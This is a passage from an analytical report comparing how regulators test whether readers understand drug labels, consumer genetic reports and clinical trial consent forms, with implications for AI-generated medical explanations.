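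Almost one in five low-literacy readers got the 911 step wrong, compared with about one in twenty of the others, so the overall result depended on how many low-literacy readers FDA had recruited. If they had made up 15 percent of the sample instead of 33 percent, and each group's results had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 92.7 percent and the label would have met the target. A minimum quota for low-literacy readers prevents a company from passing by recruiting too few of them. A separate target for them would be even safer. Among low-literacy readers alone, the lower limit was above the target for only four of the eight messages.

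Pass rates also depend on how strictly answers are marked. FDA had decided in advance to count "acceptable" answers along with fully correct ones. On the question of what the drug is for, 96.5 percent of answers were at least acceptable, but only 60.1 percent were fully correct (39.2 percent among low-literacy readers). If only fully correct answers had counted, the label would have met three of its eight targets. An imprecise answer may be good enough in an emergency, so the looser marking is defensible, but anyone comparing pass rates needs to know how strict the marking was.

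FDA accepted the label anyway but advised manufacturers to look for clearer wording on calling 911. Its reviewers had found that 22 of the 69 people who got the step wrong mentioned calling 911 when answering later questions. They also noted that people who had already heard of naloxone, whom they considered more likely to buy it, did better, with 92.5 percent getting the step right. Some of those people may have known what to do before they read the label, so the 87.7 percent among people who had not heard of naloxone is a better measure of what people can learn from it.

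FDA's most persuasive reason for accepting the shortfall was a clinical reviewer's argument that if most people who give naloxone also call 911, many people will survive who would have died without the drug. Cohen, Mahoney and colleagues (2020) published the study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *FDA initiative for drug facts label for over-the-counter naloxone*. They observed that many labels with a similar shortfall had been approved after FDA weighed benefits against risks. A preset target therefore does not bind FDA, but it makes a failure visible and forces the agency to give reasons for accepting it.

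FDA had not tested how to operate a particular spray or injector, so manufacturers still had to adapt the model label and test their own instructions. An FDA slide presentation describes a later application in which the company relied on a validated Drug Facts label and a study in which people acted out using the device. This resembles European bridging, with new evidence only for the new part. FDA approved two nonprescription naloxone sprays in 2023 (Jacobson and Powell, 2025, *Early Estimates of Awareness and Uptake of Over-The-Counter Naloxone*) and announced another in June 2026 (FDA, 2026).

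### From understanding the label to using the drug

FDA states that comprehension results do not predict what people will do. Someone with diabetes can correctly explain that diabetics should not take a drug and still take it, perhaps because they don't think their own case is serious. FDA advises against asking readers what they intend to do, since a label study cannot test behavior.

In a self-selection study, participants read the label, consider their own health and say whether the drug is right for them. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) shows several ways to calculate the result, and the choice can matter a great deal. In its invented example, 450 people can safely take a drug and 50 cannot. Of the 450, 430 choose it, and so do 25 of the 50. Overall, 91 percent make the right decision, and 94.5 percent of those who choose the drug can safely take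 it, but half the people it could harm also choose it. For a drug with serious risks, the last figure is the important one, and to make sure it has enough data, a company can recruit extra people who should not take the drug.

People who choose a drug correctly may still use it incorrectly, so FDA may want an actual-use study, in which people take the drug without a professional's guidance, under conditions like those of an ordinary purchase.

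Opill, a daily contraceptive pill from HRA Pharma, went through all of these stages. In a briefing document for its advisers, FDA (2023) said it typically sets targets for critical messages at 90 percent. HRA tested both the package label and the leaflet. It combined the label test with a self-selection study of people with a history of breast cancer, because the hormone in Opill can stimulate some tumors. NCHR, a health research and advocacy group, acknowledged in testimony that most breast cancer patients in the research correctly rejected the pill, but pointed to low comprehension among younger adolescents, including of the need for extra contraception after a missed dose.

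The actual-use study had a more basic problem because it relied on participants' own reports of their pill use. About a third had what FDA called "improbable dosing", and many reported taking more pills than they had received. The study was therefore poor evidence on whether people took the pill every day, which is essential for this type of contraceptive. HBW Insight's *First OTC Oral Contraceptive Has Advisory Panel’s Unanimous Support* reports that the advisers nevertheless all voted in favor. FDA later approved Opill. One point in its favor was that contraceptives already sold without a prescription fail more than 10 percent of the time in the first year of typical use. FDA now expects companies to test their self-reporting methods before a study begins, according to HBW Insight's *After ‘Most Difficult Part’ Of Opill Decision, FDA Expects Pre-Study Tests*.

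Merck tried three times between 2000 and 2007 to win approval for a low nonprescription dose of lovastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but FDA's advisers opposed it each time and it was not approved. Buyers had to compare their age, cholesterol readings and other heart risks with the criteria on the label, and too many people in Merck's studies chose the drug when it was not right for them. A woman reading the Opill label usually knows whether she has had breast cancer, but many people do not know their cholesterol level, and clearer wording on a label cannot tell them.

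In December 2024, FDA published a rule for drugs whose labels alone can't ensure that people choose or use them correctly (Federal Register, 2024). A company can sell such a drug without a prescription if it adds a further condition to ensure this, such as a set of screening questions. FDA postponed the rule's original start date of January 27, 2025.

### Complaints about the standard

Drug companies object to how FDA applies these requirements. Their trade group, the Consumer Healthcare Products Association (CHPA), told the agency that it was unclear what counts as success and that FDA sometimes made new demands after key studies had begun (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Stakeholders ask FDA for more clarity, predictability for nonprescription drugs*). The US Chamber of Commerce asked how FDA treats wrong answers from people who would be unlikely to buy the drug, a question that also arose with naloxone.

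CHPA's most substantial objection is that FDA holds nonprescription drugs to an ideal that prescription drugs do not meet. Patients with a prescription also misunderstand instructions and skip doses, and doctors vary in how much they explain. If 88 percent of buyers understood a label and 85 percent of patients understood the same instructions after seeing a doctor, rejecting the label would not protect anyone. But comparing the two groups on understanding alone ignores that patients with a prescription have had someone check whether the drug suits them and have someone to call when things go wrong. The comparison is more useful when FDA is deciding whether to approve a drug, as it was with naloxone, than as a reason to set a lower target before the study.

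In negotiations with CHPA, FDA agreed to clarify in guidance what it expects from these studies. When FDA asked the public in December 2025 how to bring more drugs to nonprescription sale, it still referred companies to its 2010 and 2013 guidance documents.

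## Consumer genetic reports: a 90 percent rule for each concept

Software assembles a consumer genetic report from the buyer's DNA results, so each report is personal, unlike a nonprescription drug label, which is the same for every buyer. The company sends the report straight to the buyer, with no doctor's order needed. Of the materials that regulators already test, these reports are the closest to what an AI explanation tool produces. FDA requires a comprehension test here too, and its regulations for reports on disease risk set a target of at least 90 percent correct answers on each concept.

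### From a warning letter to authorization by type

Companies began selling consumer genetic tests in 2007. Customers of 23andMe, one of the leading sellers, mail in a saliva sample, and a laboratory checks the DNA for more than 500,000 variants. The company's software then works out which versions of certain genes the customer has and produces a report.

On November 22, 2013, the FDA sent 23andMe a warning letter. The agency worried that customers might misunderstand a result and, for example, mismanage their medication (Ostergren, Gornick and colleagues, 2015, *How Well Do Customers of Direct-to-Consumer Personal Genomic Testing Services Comprehend Genetic...*). 23andMe stopped selling health reports in the US and for a time offered customers there only ancestry data, according to the University of Michigan's *Consumers of commercial genetic tests understand more than many believe*.

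FDA then allowed the health reports back one type at a time. The table draws on a 2022 FDA clearance republished by Innolitics, a medical device consultancy.

| Type of report | What it tells the customer | First authorized | FDA review before adding a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier status | Whether a healthy person could pass on an inherited disease | February 2015 | Exempt |
| Genetic health risk | Whether certain variants raise the risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's | April 2017 | Exempt |
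| Cancer risk | Whether certain variants, at first three in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes, raise the risk of cancer | March 2018 | Required |
| Drug response | How certain variants affect the body's response to medicines | October 2018 | Required |

23andMe can add reports of the exempt types without prior FDA review, but it must still meet the regulations' conditions for each type. For health-risk reports, these include a comprehension study. The company must post information about the study on a public website, so outsiders can check a report that FDA has not reviewed.

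### What the regulation requires

FDA's *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System* (2025) added the conditions for cancer reports to the federal code as 21 CFR 866.6090 in August 2025. Those conditions had applied to 23andMe since March 2018. A similar regulation, 21 CFR 866.5950, covers reports on other disease risks and has the same 90 percent minimum.

Under the cancer regulation, a physician or genetic counselor must justify the company's choice of key messages. The company then recruits people who have never used the test or dealt with the company. It uses quotas or a similar method to make the sample diverse in age and education and representative of likely buyers. Participants get a short education module that defines the terms in the reports and explains what a genetic risk means. The company randomly assigns them to different reports and tests them before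 and after, with a time limit.

The questions cover five concepts: the purpose of the test, its limitations, the results, other factors that can affect them, and the appropriate action to take. At least 90 percent of answers on each concept must be correct, though FDA can accept a different criterion for a particular concept. The requirements also apply only "as appropriate", which gives the agency more discretion.

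The genetic rule's fixed minimum is stricter than the drug standard, which lets a company propose its own target for each key message. The rule is looser in other respects. A drug label passes only if the lower limit of its confidence interval is above the target, but for a genetic report FDA accepts an observed rate of 90 percent. The regulation also defines comprehension as "selection of the correct answer", so lucky guesses count, whereas under FDA's drug guidance interviewers ask readers for their reasons. The sample has to be diverse in education, but many people with low literacy in FDA's naloxone study had finished high school, so a sample that meets this requirement may still include few such readers.

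For drug-response reports, FDA's *Classification of the Pharmacogenetic Assessment System* (2025) also requires a comprehension study, but it sets no passing percentage and leaves FDA to decide whether the study is good enough.

### Seven reports and 694 readers

According to FDA's decision summary, 23andMe tested about 120 people at each of six US sites in its main study for the 2017 authorization, which covered ten conditions. The company set quotas for gender, age, ethnicity and education. Participants went through the education module and then answered questions with a report in front of them and a moderator present.

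Each participant saw one of seven reports. Five gave different results of a test for inherited risk of harmful blood clots, one covered a condition that can damage the lungs and liver, and one covered G6PD deficiency, which can cause episodes of anemia. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of these reports and the average for all seven.

| Concept | All seven reports | Blood clots, no variant found | Blood clots, one variant found | G6PD, one variant found |
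|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 91.4 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 88.1 |
| Purpose of the test | 90.1 | 92.4 | 84.3 | 88.1 |
| Limitations of the test | 90.9 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 86.1 |
| Relevance of ethnicity | 93.6 | 95.2 | 92.2 | not tested |
| Meaning of the results | 92.3 | 100.0 | 91.2 | 73.3 |
| Other risk factors | 92.0 | 95.2 | 87.3 | 89.1 |
| Inheritance | 90.2 | not tested | not tested | 86.1 |
| Appropriate follow-up | 91.4 | 95.2 | 84.3 | 90.1 |

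Averaged across the reports, every concept reached 90 percent, and FDA accepted the study. But the G6PD report fell short on six of its seven concepts. Its result was that readers were not at risk but their children might be, and more than a quarter of readers misunderstood this. 23andMe explained that this report covered more ideas than the others and promised to expand its list of frequently asked questions. FDA authorized the report before the company had made the change. In a European user test, the company would have had to revise the text and test it on new readers.

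The report on one blood-clot variant fell short of 90 percent on four concepts, including what to do next, even though its readers had a slightly increased risk and so had more reason to act than those with no variant. About 100 people read each report, so chance could explain a score of 84 percent but not one of 73 percent. At most two of the eight averages in the table would have met the drug-label standard.

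The company also left out 70 of the 764 participants because moderators had noted that they answered without scrolling through the report. The exclusion criteria set in advance covered only people who did not respond, turn up or consent. One could justify leaving the 70 out, since people can't learn from a report they don't read, but some buyers will skim too. If half of the 70 had answered the question about the test's purpose wrongly, the overall comprehension rate on that concept would have been about 86 percent.

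FDA's summary gives the scores for each concept but not the questions, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they were.

### One study for many reports

In 2018, FDA authorized 23andMe's higher-stakes report on BRCA1 and BRCA2. Women with a harmful variant in either gene have a 45 to 85 percent chance of developing breast cancer by age 70. According to Innolitics, 23andMe did not test readers on this report and relied instead on the 2017 study.

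Later 23andMe applications relied on earlier comprehension results. In January 2019, FDA cleared the company's report on a hereditary risk of colorectal cancer. In its summary, in the Innolitics collection, 23andMe stated that the key concepts were the same as those already tested and that average comprehension ranged from 90.7 to 96.1 percent. It gave the same range in its application for a prostate cancer report, cleared in 2022, and attributed it to the 2017 study. That range matches the averages for the five blood-clot reports alone. Across all seven reports, the averages ranged from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, so the quoted range left out the company's weakest report.

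This is called bridging, and European regulators allow it for similar leaflets. The argument for it is that the reports share a format and a set of ideas, so someone who understands that a blood-clot test does not look for every variant will probably understand the same point about a cancer test. The 2017 results are evidence against assuming this, because comprehension of what the test results meant ranged from 73.3 to 100 percent across reports with the same company, education module and general design.

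Misreading a cancer report can also do more harm. The 2018 report covered only three of the more than 1,000 BRCA variants that raise the risk of cancer, and those three are most common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. A woman whose mother and aunt had breast cancer might read "no variants detected" as an all-clear, even though she may have a variant the test doesn't cover.

In August 2023, FDA let 23andMe expand its BRCA report from 3 variants to 44. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company again did no comprehension study of this report. It submitted customer service records, adverse event reports and user feedback instead, and FDA accepted them. These records can show that customers are confused or upset, but a customer who is wrongly reassured has no reason to complain. Even the 44 variants account for only about 30 to 40 percent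 of cancer-related BRCA variants among African Americans and people of European or Hispanic descent.

Research on what customers do after a result can have the same gap. 23andMe's *Study Finds That Learning of Genetic Health Risks Drives Preventive Action* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 customers who learned they had an increased risk of a serious condition. The study did not include customers whose reports found nothing, who may have skipped a screening as a result.

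FDA also agreed in 2023 to a predetermined change control plan, which lets 23andMe add BRCA variants without a new review if its laboratory tests meet preset accuracy standards. Adding variants this way is easier to defend than reusing the 2017 study for a new disease, because the report gives the same cancer risks for any harmful variant in a given gene. A new variant therefore changes very little of what the customer reads.

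In a slide presentation, 23andMe (2022) said that it had conducted many comprehension studies and had "consistently met" the 90 percent standard on each concept. The averages in the 2017 study support that claim, but the results for individual reports do not.

### What paying customers understood

As part of the Impact of Personal Genomics (PGen) study, Ostergren and colleagues tested comprehension among 1,030 people who joined in 2012 as new customers of the genetic testing companies 23andMe and Pathway Genomics. One researcher worked for 23andMe, but neither company funded the study, and the academic researchers made the final decisions about it.

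About two weeks after customers had received their own results, the researchers sent them an online survey with sample reports on invented people, in the format of whichever company they had used. Customers answered 11 questions and got an average of 8.7 right, or 79.1 percent. The University of Michigan, whose researchers led the work, presented this as good news. By FDA's standard it would have been a clear failure, because customers reached 90 percent on only 4 of the 13 questions in the survey. (There were 13 because half the customers saw one version of a report and half saw another.)

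Customers did well on simple statements. For example, 97.4 percent understood that a woman named Erin could pass a variant on to her children, and 92.7 percent understood that a man named Frank had a higher than average risk of muscle damage from his cholesterol drug.

Customers did much worse on Erin's detailed carrier reports. Half saw a report showing that she carried a variant for phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disease. Only 71.0 percent of them recognized that she most likely did not have the disease, and 63.6 percent knew that a child she had with another carrier would have a 25 percent chance of having it. The other half saw a negative result for cystic fibrosis, and only 67.2 percent of them understood that Erin most likely did not have that disease. The G6PD report that scored 73.3 percent in 23andMe's own study was difficult for the same reason, since its reader was not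 at risk of the disease but could pass it on. Customers' trouble with carrier reports appeared in two studies that used different methods and reports, so it is probably real.

Customers scored lowest on the question about Dan, a 35-year-old man with obesity. Only 59.2 percent chose the correct answer, that his genes gave him a somewhat lower than average risk of type 2 diabetes. Ostergren and colleagues suspect that customers let his weight influence their view of his genetic risk. Almost all (93.1 percent) knew that obesity was an important risk factor whatever his genes.

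Customers were more likely to score above the median if they were White, had some graduate education, or did better on short quizzes about numbers and genetics. Those aged 60 or over were less likely to do so than those under 40. Customers' confidence in their ability to understand genetic information did not significantly predict their scores, which is another reason not to rely on self-rated understanding.

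The largest difference was between the two companies. After adjusting for customers' characteristics, the odds of scoring above the median were about 13 times higher at one company than at the other. The customers saw reports in different formats, and the answer choices were not always the same, so the reports may not explain the whole gap. To secure the companies' participation, the researchers had agreed not to publish differences that either could use in marketing. They therefore did not reveal which company did better, although this would have been one of the most useful findings for buyers and regulators.

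The 79 percent does not show that 23andMe's 2017 results were inflated, because the two studies differ in many ways. Ostergren and colleagues marked strictly. When a woman's risk of Alzheimer's was "much higher" than average, they counted "somewhat higher" as wrong, and 66.0 percent got that question right. The customers in their study answered online with no moderator and no education module designed for the study, and the researchers did not remove people who had skimmed the reports. The reports also dated from before FDA's intervention, and 23andMe may have improved them since.

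On the other hand, 79 percent of the customers had a college degree, and all had been interested enough to buy a test, which should have raised their scores. The average also combines questions of very different difficulty, so it cannot be compared with a rule that applies to each concept separately. Without the questions from the 2017 study, there is no way to tell whether the higher scores came from better reports or easier questions.

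Studies of other groups are also inconclusive. *The Patient in Precision Medicine*, a review of research on materials for patients, describes a study in which members of the public and genetic counselors read the same invented results. The public interpreted them correctly 58 to 72.4 percent of the time, depending on the scenario, and did significantly worse than the counselors. The researchers recruited the public participants through Facebook, starting with the lead investigator's contacts, so that sample was mostly young, white and highly educated.

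In interviews for *Test-takers’ perspectives on consumer genetic testing for hereditary cancer risk*, 20 people described the testing company's information as clear, while a few others felt unprepared for their results or did not appreciate how serious the risks were. These are self-ratings, as were the customers' reports of confidence in the PGen study.

### A lesson before the test

The education module taught participants in 23andMe's study the vocabulary of genetic risk shortly before they answered questions about it. A buyer may open the report weeks after mailing the sample, and may never have looked at the explanatory material. The study therefore measured how well people understand a report after a lesson, and they would probably understand it less well without one.

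Buyers can also see the educational material, so it is arguably part of the product and belongs in the test. 23andMe takes this view in its slides, describing the results as evidence that the module and the reports together are adequate for over-the-counter use. FDA's regulation also requires the company to publish definitions and answers to frequently asked questions. For serious diseases with few or no treatments, the company must show customers an opt-in page that explains the implications before they can see the result.

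This is a good reply only if buyers use the material. The regulation requires the company to give the module to study participants, but does not require buyers to work through it before opening a report. Participants also had a moderator nearby, while a buyer can click past an explanation.

Testing people beforehand shows what they already knew, but not how much they then learned from the module and how much from the report. FDA's summary of the 2017 study gives only the final scores. A better design would give some participants the report without the module. If they scored much lower, the company could move the most important parts of the module into the report, where customers are more likely to read them.

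### The same result, the same words

23andMe writes its explanations in advance, and its software inserts each customer's results into what the company calls "predefined report templates". The blood-clot test, for example, looks for two variants. A customer can have zero, one or two copies of each, or the laboratory may be unable to tell, which makes 16 possible combinations. Writers can prepare text for all 16, and two customers with the same combination get the same explanation.

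23andMe could therefore show participants the same text that customers would later read, and FDA could read it too. When the G6PD report scored 73.3 percent, the company knew which text needed work. Even with this advantage, it tested reports on only three of the ten conditions that FDA authorized in 2017, and scores varied widely among the three.

A language model generates each explanation anew, so it can word the same blood-clot result differently for two customers, or for one customer who asks twice. It may mention the risk to children in one version and leave it out of another. A patient may therefore never see any of the texts that testers sampled. 23andMe's argument for reusing its 2017 study depends on new reports having the same format and key concepts as the tested ones. To make the same argument, the maker of an AI explanation tool would first have to show that its explanations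 are consistent enough that comprehension results for some would apply to the rest.

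## Consent forms: a duty to inform clearly, with no set test

People also rely on written information when deciding whether to join a clinical trial, but regulators treat consent forms differently from leaflets, drug labels and genetic reports. A researcher must explain the trial and ask for written consent. An ethics committee reviews the consent form in advance and can ask for changes. Neither US nor EU rules require anyone to test the form on ordinary readers, and neither set a target for how well readers should understand it.

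### What the rules require

The main US rules are known as the Common Rule. They were first published in 1991 and cover research that federal agencies support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires researchers to use understandable language, give people the information a reasonable person would want, and let them discuss it. The form must begin with a short presentation of the key information most likely to help someone decide whether to take part.

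Researchers must also arrange this key information to make it easier to understand. But the rules do not specify what it should contain or how to make it comprehensible, as *How are US institutions implementing the new key information requirement?* (2020) points out. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, argued in 2018 that this gave researchers both a mandate and the flexibility to test better forms, but the rules do not require such testing.

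FDA has its own consent regulation for trials of the products it oversees. The 21st Century Cures Act required FDA to bring its rules closer to the Common Rule, and FDA has taken some steps, such as letting ethics committees waive consent for certain minimal-risk studies (Ropes & Gray's *Inching Toward Harmonization* (2024)). In September 2022 it also proposed adding a key-information requirement. The June 2026 text of the regulation, in eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, requires understandable language but does not yet include that change. FDA's *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* (2024), nonbinding guidance written with another office of the health department, was still marked as a draft on the agency's website in February 2026. The draft recommends asking prospective participants what they consider key information, which is the closest it comes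 to reader testing. Moderna, a vaccine maker, asked FDA to be flexible about this recommendation, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation goes further. It requires information that is concise, clear and understandable to a layperson, and a qualified member of the research team must provide it in an interview. Article 29(5) adds that in this interview "it shall be verified that the subject has understood the information". The article does not specify how the interviewer should do this or what counts as understanding. The check is still mandatory, because Article 28 allows a trial to go ahead only if researchers have informed participants in line with these provisions. A trial application must include the participant information and the consent form, but the list of required documents does not mention a test on readers.

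Ethics committees therefore approve forms without evidence that readers understand them. They also cannot observe the conversations that follow, as Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) point out about US committees in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*.

One reason to treat trials differently from drug labels is that someone joining a trial has a researcher to ask, while someone buying a painkiller may have only the label. Another is that each trial has its own form, and testing it with several hundred readers could cost more than a small trial can afford. A user test with 20 readers would cost much less, and researchers have run a similar test on the information for an IVF trial. A target comprehension level for the form would not exclude anyone from a trial, whereas a minimum score for each participant could exclude people who read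 poorly.

### How much participants understand

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies in which researchers questioned people after they had given consent for a real trial. Some of these people were parents who had decided for a child. The table shows, for some of the main points, the average share of people who understood each one.

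| What participants should understand | Share who did (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They can leave the trial at any time | 75.8 | 70.6–80.3 |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7 | 67.9–80.5 |
| The purpose of the trial | 69.6 | 63.5–75.1 |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0 | 57.4–75.4 |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9 | 43.3–65.0 |
| Some people may get a placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3 | 38.4–67.6 |
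| Chance decides who gets which treatment (randomization) | 52.1 | 41.3–62.7 |

None of these averages reaches 80 percent, the share that a European user test requires for each question. A patient who doesn't know about randomization may think the doctor has picked the better treatment for them. Two thirds of participants appeared to understand the risks, but only 55 percent could name one. Participants also scored lower on several points when researchers asked open questions instead of offering a choice of answers.

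Pooled figures like these depend on which studies reviewers include and how they combine them. An earlier review, which also covered patients having surgery, found that only 44 percent understood that they could withdraw. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined 117 studies in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* and estimated that 39.4 percent of participants understood randomization and 4.8 percent understood placebos. The placebo figure is hard to believe because its confidence interval is less than one percentage point wide, while the interval that Tam and colleagues calculated spans almost 30 points because the studies they combined disagreed so much. Still, the Tam and Wu reviews both rank randomization and placebos as what participants understand least.

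Averages for separate points also don't show how few people understand all of them. *The reality of informed consent*, a 2021 review, concluded that only a small minority of patients clearly understood every aspect of what they had agreed to.

Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement on any point over 30 years. They suggest several explanations, including that trials have become more complex, that researchers have not tried hard enough, and that their analysis could not detect a modest improvement.

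### What raises understanding

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviews 39 randomized trials of 54 ways to improve consent, counting only understanding measured by a test. The last column of the table gives the average gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate gain and 0.8 a large one.

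| Approach | Versions tested | Significant improvement | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler or better designed form | 22 | 9 | 1.73 |
| Longer discussion | 6 | 3 | 0.53 or 1.03 |
| Video or computer presentation | 16 | 5 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Quiz with feedback | 3 | 1 | not calculated |
| Other | 7 | 2 | not calculated |

The review's abstract gives 0.53 as the gain from longer discussion, and its results section gives 1.03. Either would be a significant improvement.

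Most of the evidence that seems to favor better forms over other methods comes from people imagining that they might join a trial. Researchers tested seven of the 22 forms on people deciding whether to join a real study, and only one raised understanding significantly. That form changed the procedure, so mothers had to opt out of a study instead of opting in. Four of the others had simpler text, and scores rose by only one to three percentage points.

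Longer discussions did better with real patients, though not reliably. In a 1996 trial by Aaronson and colleagues, 230 cancer patients went through either the usual consent process alone or the usual process plus a phone conversation with an oncology nurse. The call raised the average score from 66 to 83 percent. In a trial by Tindall and colleagues, an extra conversation with the enrolling doctor raised the scores of 113 HIV patients only from 60 to 63 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

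Emanuel and colleagues ran a larger, more recent test of forms. They started with a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke-prevention trial with 2,366 participants. They rewrote it twice, as a 14-page form with simpler words, risk tables and a timeline of clinic visits, and as a three-page form adapted from FDA's draft template. FDA intended the template as a summary at the start of a full form, not a replacement for one. They randomly assigned 334 US adults to read one version online and answer 14 questions without looking back.

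| | 21 pages | 14 pages | 3 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score (%) | 65.7 | 79.3 | 69.3 |
| Named the drug's most common risk (%) | 31.1 | 68.2 | 57.3 |
| Understood randomization (%) | 57.3 | 73.8 | 71.0 |
| Felt well or very well informed (%) | 93.2 | 96.2 | 95.9 |

Readers understood the 14-page form best, but almost a third of them still could not name the most common risk. The three-page form was not clearly better than the original overall, since the difference could be chance. Cutting a text can remove information that readers need to answer the questions. The 14-page form also did not improve understanding among participants with less education or from minority groups. All participants were imagining that they might join a trial, so the gain of almost 14 points might shrink with real patients, as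 it did in the older studies.

Video still seems to add little to comprehension. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, a 2026 trial, compared a text-only electronic form with the same text plus one of three kinds of video. Among 884 people who agreed to join a study, 87.3 percent of those with text alone answered at least five of seven questions correctly, compared with 83.9 to 87.2 percent of those who also had a video.

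Language can make a much bigger difference. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, a 2026 study, 91 people with limited English took part in a simulated consent discussion about cancer drugs. Of those who received a bilingual form, 60.0 percent understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 34.8 percent of those who received a form only in English.

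### Teach-back, a check on each patient

A comprehension test shows whether a text works for a group of readers. Teach-back is a check on one patient during the conversation. The clinician asks the patient to repeat the information in their own words, and explains it again if they cannot. It is one way for EU researchers to carry out the duty to verify understanding. For randomization, it might go like this:

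1. The researcher explains in two or three sentences that a computer will decide by chance which of two tablets the patient gets.
2. The researcher asks the patient to explain this back, and presents the question as a check on the explanation: "I want to be sure I made that clear. How would you tell your family who chooses your tablet?"
3. The patient answers, "The doctor will give me whichever one suits me." The patient may be quite confident, but the answer shows that they have not understood.
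4. The researcher tries a different explanation, such as a comparison with tossing a coin, because the same sentences would probably fail again.
5. The researcher asks once more, and goes on to the next point only when the patient has this one right.

Asking patients "Do you understand?" would not serve the same purpose, because most would say yes, just as more than nine in ten readers of the 21-page form felt well informed.

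In the review by Nishimura and colleagues, the closest approach to teach-back was a trial by Eyler and colleagues with people who had a mental illness. Staff asked questions while they explained a study, and gave the correct answer after each reply. People who got the questions scored 67 percent, compared with 57 percent for those who did not, but only 32 people took part and the difference was not significant. In a trial by Taub and colleagues, 100 older volunteers either answered a quiz once or repeated it up to three times if they got anything wrong. Repeating it raised the average score from 69 to 89 percent, but some volunteers may simply have learned the answers, which is harder when patients have to explain something in their own words. These results are encouraging but are weak evidence for teach-back itself.

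Teach-back's big advantage over a comprehension test is that it works with any text, including one that a language model wrote a minute earlier for a single patient. A chatbot could also ask the questions, although it would have to judge the answers itself. Teach-back's weaknesses come from relying on one person in one conversation. A busy clinician may skip it or accept a vague answer, and a researcher who needs participants has a reason to judge answers generously. An ethics committee cannot see how well anyone did it. If a sentence in the form misleads four patients in ten, staff must correct the same mistake repeatedly unless someone tells the form's author. A test with ten readers would probably expose that sentence before any patient saw it.

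### Consent forms from language models

Language models can rewrite a long consent form in seconds, but two recent evaluations did not establish whether patients understood the results.

In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025) used the model Mistral 8x22B to write consent forms for clinical trials. They assessed the forms for readability, understandability and actionability, which formulas and expert checklists cover, but did not ask patients questions about the content.

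*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which GPT-4 summarized consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80 percent of the people surveyed reported that the summaries improved their understanding and made them more interested. This understanding was self-rated, and greater interest is not necessarily good, because a consent form should help people decide, not persuade them to join. GPT-4 made errors when it went beyond the text of the form. It also wrote multiple-choice questions to check understanding, which matched human annotations more than 85 percent of the time. Models may therefore help draft a comprehension test, but this result does not show how many patients would pass it.

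Newer models would probably write better forms, but reading grades and how well informed readers feel might not show it. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, the 14-page and three-page forms had similar reading grades, with the three-page form's slightly better, and almost everyone felt well informed by either. Yet readers of the 14-page form scored ten points higher on comprehension.

Consent forms are among the easier AI texts to test. If a model drafts one form and an ethics committee approves it, every participant reads the same text, and researchers can test it on readers first. Testing is harder when a tool rewrites the approved form for each participant, because the committee has not seen what any of them will read.

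### Does a conversation make advance testing unnecessary?

There is a serious case for relying on a conversation, because a good researcher notices confusion, answers questions and adapts to the patient, which no printed form can do. FDA's guidance treats consent as a process that has to help people understand, not just as a signature on a form, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Informed Consent*. Some evidence also suggests that a conversation can make up for a poor form. In the review by Nishimura and colleagues, better forms produced a gain of 2.60 standard deviations when people read them alone, but only 0.33 when a member of staff was present. The second figure rests on two trials and could be chance. If staff can fill the gaps in a bad form, improving and testing the form will achieve less.

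The pooled figures are the main evidence against this argument. Tam and colleagues studied participants who had gone through consent for real trials, which normally includes a conversation with staff, and only about half understood randomization.

Some participants may have understood and then forgotten, since researchers questioned some groups months or even years later. But in the pooled data, participants questioned later did significantly worse only at naming a risk and understanding confidentiality. The delay had no detectable effect on understanding of randomization or placebos, so forgetting probably does not explain those low scores. Participants might have done even worse without a conversation, but the conversations they had were not enough.

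A conversation that includes a proper check of understanding might still be enough. The studies in the pooled data date from before the EU adopted its duty to verify understanding in 2014, and they do not show what happens when staff use teach-back with every participant. Comparing people who joined European trials before and after the duty took effect would be a good way to find out. The quality of the form would still matter, because staff often use it as the script for what they tell participants.

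The argument is weaker for AI explanations of test results. A researcher has to talk to each participant before any trial procedure, but many patients see a test result before they hear from a clinician. A patient who mistakes an AI explanation for an all-clear has no reason to call the doctor, so the conversation that would correct the mistake may never happen.

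## AI-simplified scan reports and health texts: what trials measured

A language model can rewrite a scan report in everyday words in seconds, and researchers have run dozens of studies of how readers respond to the results. Most measured how well readers thought they understood the text, and only a few tested their understanding. Nearly all the studies used one-off texts, so readers could not ask follow-up questions.

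### Scan reports that patients rated

In April and May 2025, researchers in Munich enrolled 200 adults with cancer who had had a routine CT scan to check on their disease (*A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification*, 2025). They assigned patients alternately to two groups of 100. One group got standard reports, and the other got versions simplified by Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and reviewed by a radiologist. Patients then rated the reports on nine seven-point scales covering mental effort, comprehension and usefulness.

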